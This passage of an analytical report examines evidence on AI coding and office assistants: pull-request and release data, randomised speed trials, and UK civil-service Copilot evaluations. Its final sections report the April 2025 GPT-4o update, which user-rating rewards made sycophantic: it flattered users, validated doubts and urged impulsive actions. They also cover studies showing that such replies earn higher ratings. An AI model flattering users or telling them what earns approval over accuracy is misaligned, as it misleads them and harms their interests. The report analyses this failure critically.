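The number of pull requests across the company tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. The share that got at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from 19% to 84%. Pull requests that got a careful human review waited longer than before the surge, so the company kept up mainly by giving fewer of them that kind of review. Reviewers elsewhere described similar pressure in the survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026). Most respondents said that AI had increased the volume of pull requests, and they described low-effort submissions from newcomers as a problem.

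The merge rate, the share of pull requests that reviewers accept, was one of two common measures of quality that barely moved at the company during this time. It fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The drop matters more than it seems to because the number of pull requests per developer doubled. If the two rates apply to the start and end of the comparison, the average developer went from about two unmerged pull requests a month to between six and seven.

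The merge rate shows that most of the extra code went into the product instead of piling up. It is weak evidence of the code's quality, because code has to pass review to be merged, and the company had changed how it reviewed code. A pull request that a colleague approves without comment counts the same as one that a colleague has read line by line.

The second measure, the revert rate, fell slightly. It is the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change. This is better evidence because it depends on what happened after the merge, and the rate would probably have risen if much of the new code had broken the product at once. But because the total number of pull requests grew, the number of reverts per developer still rose by about 1.4 times, so there were more failures to deal with. The rate also misses faults that developers repair with a new change, faults that nobody has found yet,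 and code that works but is hard to maintain.

To fill part of this gap, He and colleagues checked whether developers had to fix AI-authored code soon after merging it. Within a week of merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other code. They were also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests they were just busier. Together with the revert rate, this is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. A slow decline would be much harder to detect, especially because AI's share of pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025, only months before the data end.

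The count of pull requests also leaves out cost. Spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, and spending per pull request rose more than tenfold. At about $19 each, pull requests that the company needed are still cheap compared with an engineer's time.

### From lines of code to software people use

He and colleagues had no release records, so they could not tell how much of the extra code reached customers. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked code further towards release, using public activity by more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because developers in the same year might have been using AI without leaving a public trace.

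The paper separates three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types, interactive agents edit files while the developer watches, and autonomous agents work on a task independently and return a finished pull request. The table shows the estimated increase 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, and its last column shows the combined effect of all three.

| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | All three combined |
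|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | 30% |

Excluding autonomous agents, coding activity, measured by commits, rose by about 145%, almost five times the 30% gain in releases. The usual summary of these results somewhat exaggerates the gap by giving 180% for commits, which includes autonomous agents, alongside the same 30% for releases, which does not because the paper could not isolate their effect on releases. The release figures are also less certain than the others, because they cover only developers who had published a release shortly before adopting the tool, about 12% of those who adopted agents.

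The largest drop in the table is between lines and files. Some of that drop is probably not a real loss, since an agent may use more lines to do the same thing. Verbosity does not explain the later drop from pull requests to projects and releases, where people still have to decide what to build, test it and judge whether it is ready.

Demirer and colleagues describe this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous one with further effort, much of it human. If output at one stage grows by a factor *A*, output at the next grows by

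[θ × *A*^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ is how strongly the next stage depends on the incoming material, and σ is how easily that material can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which make ρ equal to −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From that increase, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files (1.51 observed) and, four stages later, 1.09 times as many releases (1.10 observed). With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by at most 59% if human effort there stayed the same.

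The close fit is less impressive than it looks, because the model matches only five observations using two adjustable values, and Demirer and colleagues call it highly stylised. The results for agents are perhaps more informative. Interactive agents raised files, commits and pull requests by more than the formula predicts, presumably because they help directly at those stages. The gap between code and releases could therefore narrow as tools do more of the later work.

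A release does not show that people used the product, so Demirer and colleagues counted new products in app stores and measured their use in the first three months. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, and the number of new Chrome browser extensions more than doubled from its 2023 level. Total early use of each month's new products did not rise with their number. Ratings of new iPhone apps and downloads of new Android apps were roughly stable, while downloads of new Chrome extensions continued to fall.

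Flat totals alone would not mean the new apps were worthless, because people have limited time for apps and the new ones might suit their users better than the old ones. But the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%, and the share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%. Many of the additional products apparently found almost no users. The data don't show whether they were poor or whether users never came across them in a more crowded store.

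The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which has no download count in a public store. An employer could still follow the same chain by checking whether customers or colleagues use a new feature a few months after its release. Such usage data arrives late and depends on much besides the coding assistant, so it is tempting to go back to counting pull requests.

### Timing developers with and without AI

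Output counts also don't show whether AI speeds up a given piece of work. Randomised trials can test this more directly, but early trials produced conflicting results. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex task and estimated that AI reduced the time they spent on it by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

A year later, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got the opposite result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers supplied 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI, though they had expected it to cut their time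 by 24% and believed after the study that it had cut it by 20%.

This slowdown occurred in a small group working on mature code with early-2025 tools. Results from the company He and colleagues studied also suggest that the kind of code matters. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller increase could be due to chance.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, using newer tools and recruiting 47 new developers alongside ten of the original ones. METR (2026) reported that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change.

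METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part, possibly also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept tasks out of the trial because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided issues that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI saves the most time. Tasks had also become harder to time, because developers often work on something else while waiting for an agent.

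METR thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much. The 19% slowdown is therefore not a reliable estimate for current tools. The gap between how much faster developers feel and how fast they actually work is a more lasting reason for caution, and METR still warns that developers' own estimates can be quite unreliable. An employer that relies on surveying its programmers could easily get even the direction of the effect wrong.

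### What AI companies report about their own code

AI companies prefer to publish the share of their code that AI writes. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. According to *When AI builds itself*, Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

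The share of code written by AI can rise without any gain in output. If engineers write 1,000 lines a week and an assistant adds 4,000, the AI share is 80%, whether those 4,000 lines are a new product or something that needed only 500. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) estimated both the AI share and its effect on output from the work of 160,000 developers on GitHub. AI wrote about 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised output, measured in code contributions, by only 3.6%.

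Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. This figure counts code at the stage where Demirer and colleagues found by far the largest increase and the weakest link to releases. According to the news site Tokenfeed, Anthropic calls lines of code an imperfect metric and says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain. Tokenfeed also reports that 130 employees put the gain at four times in an internal survey, and that the company believes the real number is somewhat lower. METR's trial is another reason to doubt the employees' figure. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites METR's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

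Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is more cautious about the outcome that matters most to the company. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic says AI has made its research significantly faster but does not yet believe that the work is moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This is compatible with eight times as much code. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the constraint at Anthropic, and that the company explains this by Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about speeding up one part of a process. If writing code took half of all research time and became eight times faster, while everything else stayed the same, the whole would speed up by

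1 / (0.5 + 0.5/8) = 1.8 times.

The half is an invented figure, but any smaller share would give an even smaller gain.

Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", which measures the work more directly than a count of lines does. However, Anthropic's own models did the rating. Gong and colleagues checked their LLM judge against human labels, and the index needs a similar check by people with no stake in the result. Even an accurate index would measure only how Claude and the staff divide the work, so Claude could lead a growing share of the research without the research moving any faster.

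## Satisfaction and reported time saved in the British civil service

Most office work produces nothing as easy to count as a merged pull request, so employers usually ask staff whether an assistant helps. The British government did this in a three-month trial from September 2024 that gave Microsoft 365 Copilot to 20,000 staff in 12 public bodies. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) put the average time saved at 26 minutes a day. In a statement published by UK Parliament (2025), a minister said that the trial had used "a robust methodology".

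Two participating departments also published their own evaluations. The Department for Business and Trade's *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) relies mainly on diaries, while the Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) compares users with non-users. Because both departments belonged to the larger trial, the three results overlap and do not independently confirm each other.

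| | Cross-government | Business and Trade | Work and Pensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences | 20,000 | 1,000 | 3,549 |
| Who got them | Varied by department | About 70% volunteers, 30% chosen at random | Volunteers and people nominated by colleagues |
| Responses from users | 7,115 (about 36%) | 300 usable diaries (32%) | 1,716 (48%) |
| Comparison group | None | 6 people interviewed, 5 observed | 2,535 people surveyed (27% of those invited) |
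| Observed, not reported | Usage data for 14,500 people | Usage data, and 11 people doing set tasks | None of the outcomes |
| Time saved | 26 minutes a day | From −0.6 to 1.3 hours per task, depending on the task | 19 minutes a day |

### Where the 26 minutes came from

Towards the end of the trial, the Government Digital Service asked users how much time Copilot saved them on an average day. They chose from bands running from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts counted the top band as 60 minutes and every other band as its midpoint. The average was 26 minutes a day, or about 13 days over a working year. Computer Weekly later described the results as "demonstrating" that civil servants could save nearly two weeks a year.

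The arithmetic is reasonable, but it relies on people's guesses about how long their day would have taken without the tool. Such guesses can be badly wrong. The programmers METR studied, for example, believed AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

People who had stopped using Copilot also seem to have been less likely to answer the survey. Usage data shows that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days, but only 2% of respondents said they had not used it at all. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since someone who tried Copilot once in October could be inactive by December, but the gap is large. If everyone who didn't respond had saved no time, the average across all 20,000 would be about 9 minutes. If they had all responded, the average they reported would probably have been between 9 and 26 minutes.

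The Government Digital Service could not establish how people used the time they reported saving. Respondents said they spent less time on mundane tasks and more on strategic work, but nobody measured whether that work improved.

### What 72% satisfaction leaves out

The Department for Business and Trade gave some licences to a random sample of its UK staff, which could have shown how volunteers differ from everyone else. But volunteers sent in 82% of the diaries. About 35% of volunteers returned a usable diary, compared with about 18% of the people chosen at random. The department found no significant difference in satisfaction between the two groups, so it did not reweight its results. However, the comparison included only about 54 randomly chosen people, all of them willing to fill in a diary, and the other 250 or so may have been less keen.

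Of the 300 people whose diaries the department analysed, 72% were satisfied or very satisfied with Copilot and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied. Another 19% skipped the question. The 72% is about 215 of the 1,000 people who had a licence, and the diaries don't show how most of the others felt.

The department also calculated a Net Promoter Score, a common measure of willingness to recommend a service. It asked people how likely they were to recommend Copilot to a colleague, from 0 to 10, and subtracted the percentage who answered 0–6 from the percentage who answered 9 or 10:

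49 − 18 = 31.

The department calls this a good score. The formula gives no weight to the 32% who answered 7 or 8. A tool that 60% of people loved and 29% disliked would also score 31.

Ratings of individual tasks are more useful than overall ratings for deciding what to do next. Users were satisfied with 54% of the presentations they made with Copilot and 57% of the scheduling tasks. They were dissatisfied with 36% of the scheduling tasks, even though the overall dissatisfaction rate was below 1%. Satisfaction was at least 74% for every other type of task.

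### Counting wasted work as time lost

The diaries covered one week for each person, usually in November 2024. For every task with Copilot, people recorded how long it took and how long they thought it would have taken without Copilot. They also noted whether they had used the output and whether they would have done the task that week without a licence. The department then calculated the saving as follows:

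- If the person used the output and would have done the task anyway, the saving is the estimated time without Copilot minus the time taken with it.
- If the person did not use the output, or did the task only because Copilot was available, the saving is minus the time taken with Copilot.

Here is an invented week with four tasks:

| Task | Hours without Copilot (estimate) | Hours with Copilot | Simple saving | Saving under the department's rule |
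|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing, used | 2.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Long email, used | 0.5 | 0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Slides, discarded | 1.5 | 0.75 | +0.75 | −0.75 |
| Illustration, made only because Copilot could do it | 1.5 | 0.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Total | 5.5 | 2.5 | +3.0 | 0 |

If a survey measured only how much faster each task went, this employee's saving would be recorded as three hours, but under the department's rule Copilot saved no time over the week.

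The rule had a large effect on the real diaries too. These are the average hours saved per task for some of the activities, starting with the largest saving before adjustment:

| Task | Before adjustment | After adjusting for unused outputs | After also adjusting for extra tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
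| Summarising research | 1.6 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Writing an email | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Scheduling | 0 | −0.5 | −0.6 |

When the fifteen activities in the department's full table are weighted by how often people recorded them, the average saving falls from a little over an hour per task to just under half an hour. Brainstorming had the largest saving before adjustment, but much of it came from sessions that would not otherwise have taken place. Under the rule, people lost time on image generation, even though they were satisfied with at least 74% of the results. The figures for images and scheduling are rough because they come from only 22 and 14 tasks.

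The choice of rule also helps explain why the evaluations disagree. Users in the cross-government trial reported saving 9 minutes on tasks such as scheduling meetings, and Work and Pensions estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day on scheduling. Neither evaluation subtracted time for outputs that nobody used. Business and Trade did, but it found no saving on scheduling even before the subtraction.

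The adjustment improves on a simple estimate of time saved, though it can be too harsh. An employee who spends an hour writing a guide that the team has needed for years may have used the time well, but the rule counts that hour as lost. The rule also leaves out the time colleagues spend reading longer documents or correcting mistakes.

It also cannot correct bad guesses. Some people had evidently misread the question and entered minutes as hours, and the department removed the errors it could identify. Before that, the reported savings for every type of task centred on roughly zero, with most of the extreme values on the positive side. The department kept 1,411 of the 1,424 recorded tasks in its calculations, so a minority of large claims probably still raised the averages considerably.

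### Watching people do the work

The Department for Business and Trade checked the diaries by watching 11 people do fictional work tasks. Six analysed a dataset in Excel and presented the results on a PowerPoint slide, three with Copilot and three without. The other five summarised two reports and wrote a short email about the results, three with Copilot and two without. An analyst who did not know who had used Copilot scored the work from 1 to 5.

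| Task | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without | Quality with | Quality without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excel analysis | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slide | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Summarising reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 3 |
| Writing an email | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

Copilot users wrote better summaries and were much faster. They also finished the slide nearly eight minutes faster, but their average accuracy score was 1.5, while everyone without Copilot got full marks. A measure of time saved would count both tasks as successes. In Excel, Copilot users were slower and less accurate, although the diaries had shown a saving of 0.6 hours for data analysis even after adjustment.

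Each side had only two or three people, so one skilled or careless participant could change any of these averages. The department therefore advises caution and treats the sessions as a supplement to the diaries. It is less cautious in its conclusion, where it says that the observed tasks showed similar trends to the diaries and that this suggested bias had little effect on the reported savings. But it reports in the results section that two of the four tasks, data analysis and presentations, conflicted with the diaries.

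The department considers the email results consistent because both savings were small. But the saving was 13 seconds in the observed task and 12 minutes (0.2 hours) in the diaries. Twelve minutes is longer than either group in the observed task took to write the whole email. Real emails may well be harder than the one in the test, so the difference does not prove that the diaries were wrong, but the test hardly confirms them.

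### Errors and permitted use

The department asked diary keepers whether they had come across false or misleading information that Copilot presented as fact. Of the 300, 22% said yes, 43% said no and 11% were unsure, while most of the rest did not answer. The 22% is the share of people who noticed an error, so it cannot be converted into an error rate. Someone who checks every figure will find more mistakes than someone who trusts the tool, so better user training could raise the share. Some interviewees said they did not check everything thoroughly, particularly work they were not going to share.

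Checking time is similarly hard to interpret. For emails, people spent less time checking in 51% of cases than they would have without Copilot. For presentations, they spent more time checking in 30% of cases. Less checking could mean that the draft was good or that the user trusted it too much. The department would have needed to inspect a sample of the finished work to find out which.

None of the 13 pilot participants interviewed mentioned using Copilot against departmental policy. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because people rarely volunteer this to their employer. Some had not read the security guidance, or thought it did not apply to them. Others confused the licensed Copilot with Copilot Chat, a separate tool they could also use, and were so unsure of the rules that they avoided legitimate uses. A low number of policy breaches would therefore not have shown that staff understood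 the policy.

### No evidence of a gain, and evidence of no gain

The evaluation "did not find evidence that time savings have led to improved productivity". Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025) reported this in its headline as "no productivity improvement", which is a stronger claim. The department explains that productivity gains were not a key aim of the evaluation and that it collected little data on them. Its research questions on productivity were about time savings and extra work, so it used time saved as a proxy for productivity.

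Its main evidence from outside the pilot came from interviews with six colleagues without licences, who had not noticed any improvement. They could easily have missed one, since a colleague may never know if a policy official saves two hours a week and spends them checking a briefing more carefully. A large gain across whole teams would have been harder to miss, so the interviews are slight evidence against a gain of that kind.

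Staff may also have spent the saved time on activities that do not raise output, such as the strategic work, training and lunchtime walks that interviewees mentioned. An employer might be happy to pay for these, but it would need to say so before claiming the hours as a financial return. Thomas and Woolgar (2025) wrote in *Discover DBT's M365 Copilot evaluation report* that the department was still assessing value for money.

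### The regression behind the 19 minutes

The Department for Work and Pensions tried to estimate what users would have done without Copilot, a question the other two evaluations had largely not addressed. It surveyed licence holders in February 2025 and people without licences, from similar grades and business areas, in March. Both groups reported how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. The department used the low end of each time range, so it counted 15 to 30 minutes as 15.

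It then used regression, a statistical method for comparing people who are alike on other measured characteristics. In simplified form, the equation is

*Y*ᵢ = α + β × *Copilot*ᵢ + γ × *X*ᵢ + εᵢ.

This works like the MedTech equation, with the time measure as the outcome *Y* and β as the estimated effect of Copilot. *Copilot* is 1 for licence holders and 0 for everyone else, *X* is the control variables, γ is their effects, and α is a single baseline for all employees. The department estimated this equation together with similar ones for job satisfaction and work quality, a technique called seemingly unrelated regression. This can make the estimates more precise, but it doesn't correct for unmeasured differences between licence holders and other employees.

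The department estimated a saving of 10 to 12 minutes after controlling for business area, grade, gender, age, job and health. The estimate rose to 19 minutes when it also controlled for interest in AI, and stayed there when it added experience with AI tools. The department suggests that people who are keen on AI may spend longer on these tasks anyway, for example because they like to refine their emails, so a simple comparison understates the time Copilot saves them.

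That may be right, but nearly half the final estimate depends on users' recollection, after months with Copilot, of how interested they had been in a licence when they first heard of the tool at the department. Someone who had come to like Copilot could easily remember being keener than they were. The answers would then partly reflect the effect of using Copilot, and controlling for them could push the estimate in either direction. The two groups also differed most in initial interest. Its association with having a licence was 0.48 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), compared with 0.16 or less for job role, age, grade and directorate.

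It is also unclear what the 19 minutes means. The department presents it as the average daily saving across eight tasks, which many readers will take to be the total. However, it is the average of the estimates for the individual tasks, which range from 9 minutes for meeting notes to 26 for searching and add up to 155. An employee who did all eight tasks every day would apparently save more than two and a half hours, yet when the department asked users directly, only 30% said they saved more than one. Not everyone does every task daily, but the two sets of answers are still hard to reconcile. Differences between the groups that the controls missed could be part of the reason.

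The department does deserve credit for writing its analysis plan before it collected the data and correcting for the eleven main tests it ran. This makes it less likely that the analysts picked out a lucky result. The remaining weaknesses come from the design of the trial:

- **Volunteers.** Managers and colleagues often influenced who got a licence, and the department gave licences out on a first-come, first-served basis. Users may have been more motivated or had different work in ways the survey did not record. The Australian government's Digital Transformation Agency lists the same problem for its own Copilot trial, in which participants nominated themselves.
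- **No baseline.** The department did not measure anyone's working time before the trial. If licence holders already wrote emails faster than their colleagues, the regression could credit that difference to Copilot. Gong and colleagues could compare each MedTech employee with the same employee in earlier months, which was impossible here.
- **Self-report.** The comparison group makes the statistics better without making the answers more accurate. The department warns that people who wanted to keep Copilot may have given favourable answers. The survey ran about a month before licences were due to expire, and 77% of users were extremely interested in an extension.

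When employees want to keep the tool, a research question can become something like a target, even if nobody lies. An employee who can't decide between two bands may choose the higher one if the tool's renewal seems to depend on the answer.

Randomly assigning access would address the first weakness and much of the second, but staff would still have to estimate their own time unless someone measured it.

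### What satisfaction does measure

Satisfaction scores are more reliable when the question is about users' own experience. In the cross-government trial, 82% of respondents said they would not want to go back to working without Copilot. At the Department for Work and Pensions, half of users recalled being extremely interested in getting a licence, and 77% wanted to keep one. Users may misremember their earlier interest, but the 77% figure directly measures current demand. If most users had not minded losing the tool, that would have been a good reason to doubt the time savings they reported.

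The evaluations also give fairly convincing evidence that Copilot helps some people with disabilities. Neurodivergent respondents at Business and Trade were more likely than others to recommend it, at the 95% confidence level. The department tested many groups, so this result could be due to chance, but the interviews support it. A user with ADHD said that Copilot had "levelled the playing field". Another, who has a hearing disability, no longer had to worry about missing something important in meetings. Some users found it hard to readjust when their licences ended, and people with disabilities seemed to find it hardest.

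For these users, less strain is a benefit in itself, and they are the best judges of it. It could be entirely absent from a figure for average time saved. An employer could reasonably keep licences for them even if Copilot saved the department no time overall.

### Later government trials

HM Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority, has since run a trial with 3,000 randomly allocated licences. Collab365 Spaces' *HMRC trial gives Copilot adoption a cautious productivity baseline* reports that participants saved 2–3% of their working week, or about 60 minutes, after the authority adjusted for uneven use and bias in who answered the survey. Office Watch's *Copilot Saves “43 Minutes a Day”?* converts this to roughly 12 minutes a day, less than half the cross-government figure. Random allocation and the adjustments may explain the lower figure, but the trials also involved different staff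 and perhaps different versions of Copilot. The 60-minute figure still relies on users' own estimates.

The 43-minute figure comes from a National Health Service trial with more than 30,000 staff. Digital Health's *Major NHS trial of AI-powered productivity tool delivers cost savings* (2025) notes that this trial also relied on savings reported by participants. NHS England's *500,000 NHS staff to get new artificial intelligence tools* still cites the figure in announcing Copilot for 505,000 clinicians and support staff. Most of them were not in the trial, so forecasting their savings requires evidence about people who did not volunteer or answer a survey as well as those who did.

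## User ratings and the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025

In the civil service trials, satisfaction scores informed a decision about licences. A developer can also use ratings to train the model, so that users' approval changes the answers they get. The best-documented case is ChatGPT, a public product rather than an internal assistant. OpenAI published an account of how users' ratings shaped an update to its model GPT-4o and then contributed to the company's decision to release it.

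The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users even when this was inaccurate or against their interests. When one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". OpenAI also found that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time.

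### Thumbs up as a training signal

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models by scoring their answers with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weights of these signals shape how the trained model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This was sensible because a thumbs down usually means something went wrong. But OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

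An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. With weights of 0.8 for the primary signal and 0.2 for ratings, the honest answer wins by 7.2 to 6.6. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.4. The honest answer still leads by 2 points on the primary signal, but that lead no longer makes up for its 5-point deficit on ratings.

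In what it called an early assessment, OpenAI attributed the sycophancy to the ratings in combination with other changes in the update, which also altered how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) give a more definite account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation that draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI's teams identified the cause as too much weight on conversations that users had liked. OpenAI's account includes no results from a version trained without the ratings, so it is unclear how much of the sycophancy the ratings caused.

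### How good test results outweighed the testers

Before a launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had experienced staff try the model, and did an A/B test, in which a small share of users got the new version. The automated evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

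Some of the expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against favourable numbers. It relied on the numbers and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

The numbers were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn user approval and then tested it partly by checking whether users approved. A model trained this way should do well in such a test even if its answers haven't improved. The testers' impressions were a more independent check.

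The two accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the New York Times that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel before the release to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, OpenAI ignored a clearer warning than it has described. OpenAI could also have tested for sycophancy, since Anthropic had developed a test in 2022.

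OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the problems with the model's behavior were clear, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

### What OpenAI promised and what came next

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. In the fuller account on 2 May, it promised to:

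- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B results look good
- add tests for sycophancy to its launch process
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new versions early
- publish the known limitations of each update.

These commitments address the launch decision directly, though OpenAI did not say whether testers could stop a launch on their own. The promise about long-term satisfaction is harder to assess, because the company still needs a proxy for it. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published that August, OpenAI said it cared less about time spent than about whether users had done what they came for. It also said it tracked whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. But if the New York Times reporting is correct, daily return rose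 along with the ratings for the sycophantic version, so it would not have served as a counter-metric, a second number that worsens when a company meets its target in the wrong way.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that the March version OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had publicly complained that "the last couple of" updates were sycophantic. OpenAI kept the March version because it did not want to lose that version's improvements in maths, science and coding.

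The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress at the time. The cases show why a company would want to, though they don't establish that ChatGPT caused the crises, let alone that training on ratings did.

GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025, was less validating, and outside psychiatrists found it better at recognising mental health problems. Some users complained that it was cold. In October, according to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users and linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can pursue that goal by making a better product, but the target also created pressure to improve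 a number that had been higher for the sycophantic version six months earlier.

### Why ratings reward agreement

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on how people respond to an assistant that takes their side, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which users of an online forum had judged them to be wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI model for eight rounds.

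The table shows how ratings from people who got the approving replies differed from those of people who got the disapproving ones.

| | Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 804 | 801 | 800 |
| Belief that they were right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −21% | −10% |
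| Rated quality of the reply | +9% | +15% | +9% |

In the live chat, people who talked to the approving model also trusted it more and were 13% more willing to use it again. It would therefore have received a higher satisfaction score, even though it left people less willing to apologise.

However, the comparison is quite extreme. In the live chat, Cheng and colleagues told one model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and a second model to treat them as the opposite, according to their 2025 preprint of the same title. No group talked to a neutral model, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The experiments therefore show that people prefer approval to condemnation, and the gap between a slightly flattering assistant and a balanced one may be smaller. The second model condemned people whatever they had done, so some of them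 may have been right to give it lower ratings.

Asking users whether the assistant is fair would not solve the problem, because participants called the approving model "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one.

Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 widely used models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. When a forum's community had judged the person posting to be in the wrong, the models still sided with that person in 51% of cases. The test used a version of GPT-4o that was older than the withdrawn update, so the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably strengthened an existing tendency to side with users. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

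Ordinary training data contains the same preference. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) cites an earlier finding by Sharma and colleagues that people comparing two answers are more likely to choose the one that matches the user's views. It also summarises the mathematics in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026). Roughly, training makes a model more agreeable if its agreeable answers earn a higher average reward than the other answers it already tends to give.

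Even a small difference in reward can have a large effect. In a common idealised model of training, the odds of an agreeable answer grow by a factor of

e^(*s* × *g*),

where *g* is the extra reward for agreeing and *s* is how hard the developer pushes the model towards high rewards. Suppose half of a model's answers are agreeable at first and *g* is 0.5. At *s* = 1 the share rises to 62%, at *s* = 4 to 88%, and at *s* = 8 to 98%. Users' preference for agreement is the same throughout. Only the pressure has changed.

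### Training on heart reactions at Meta

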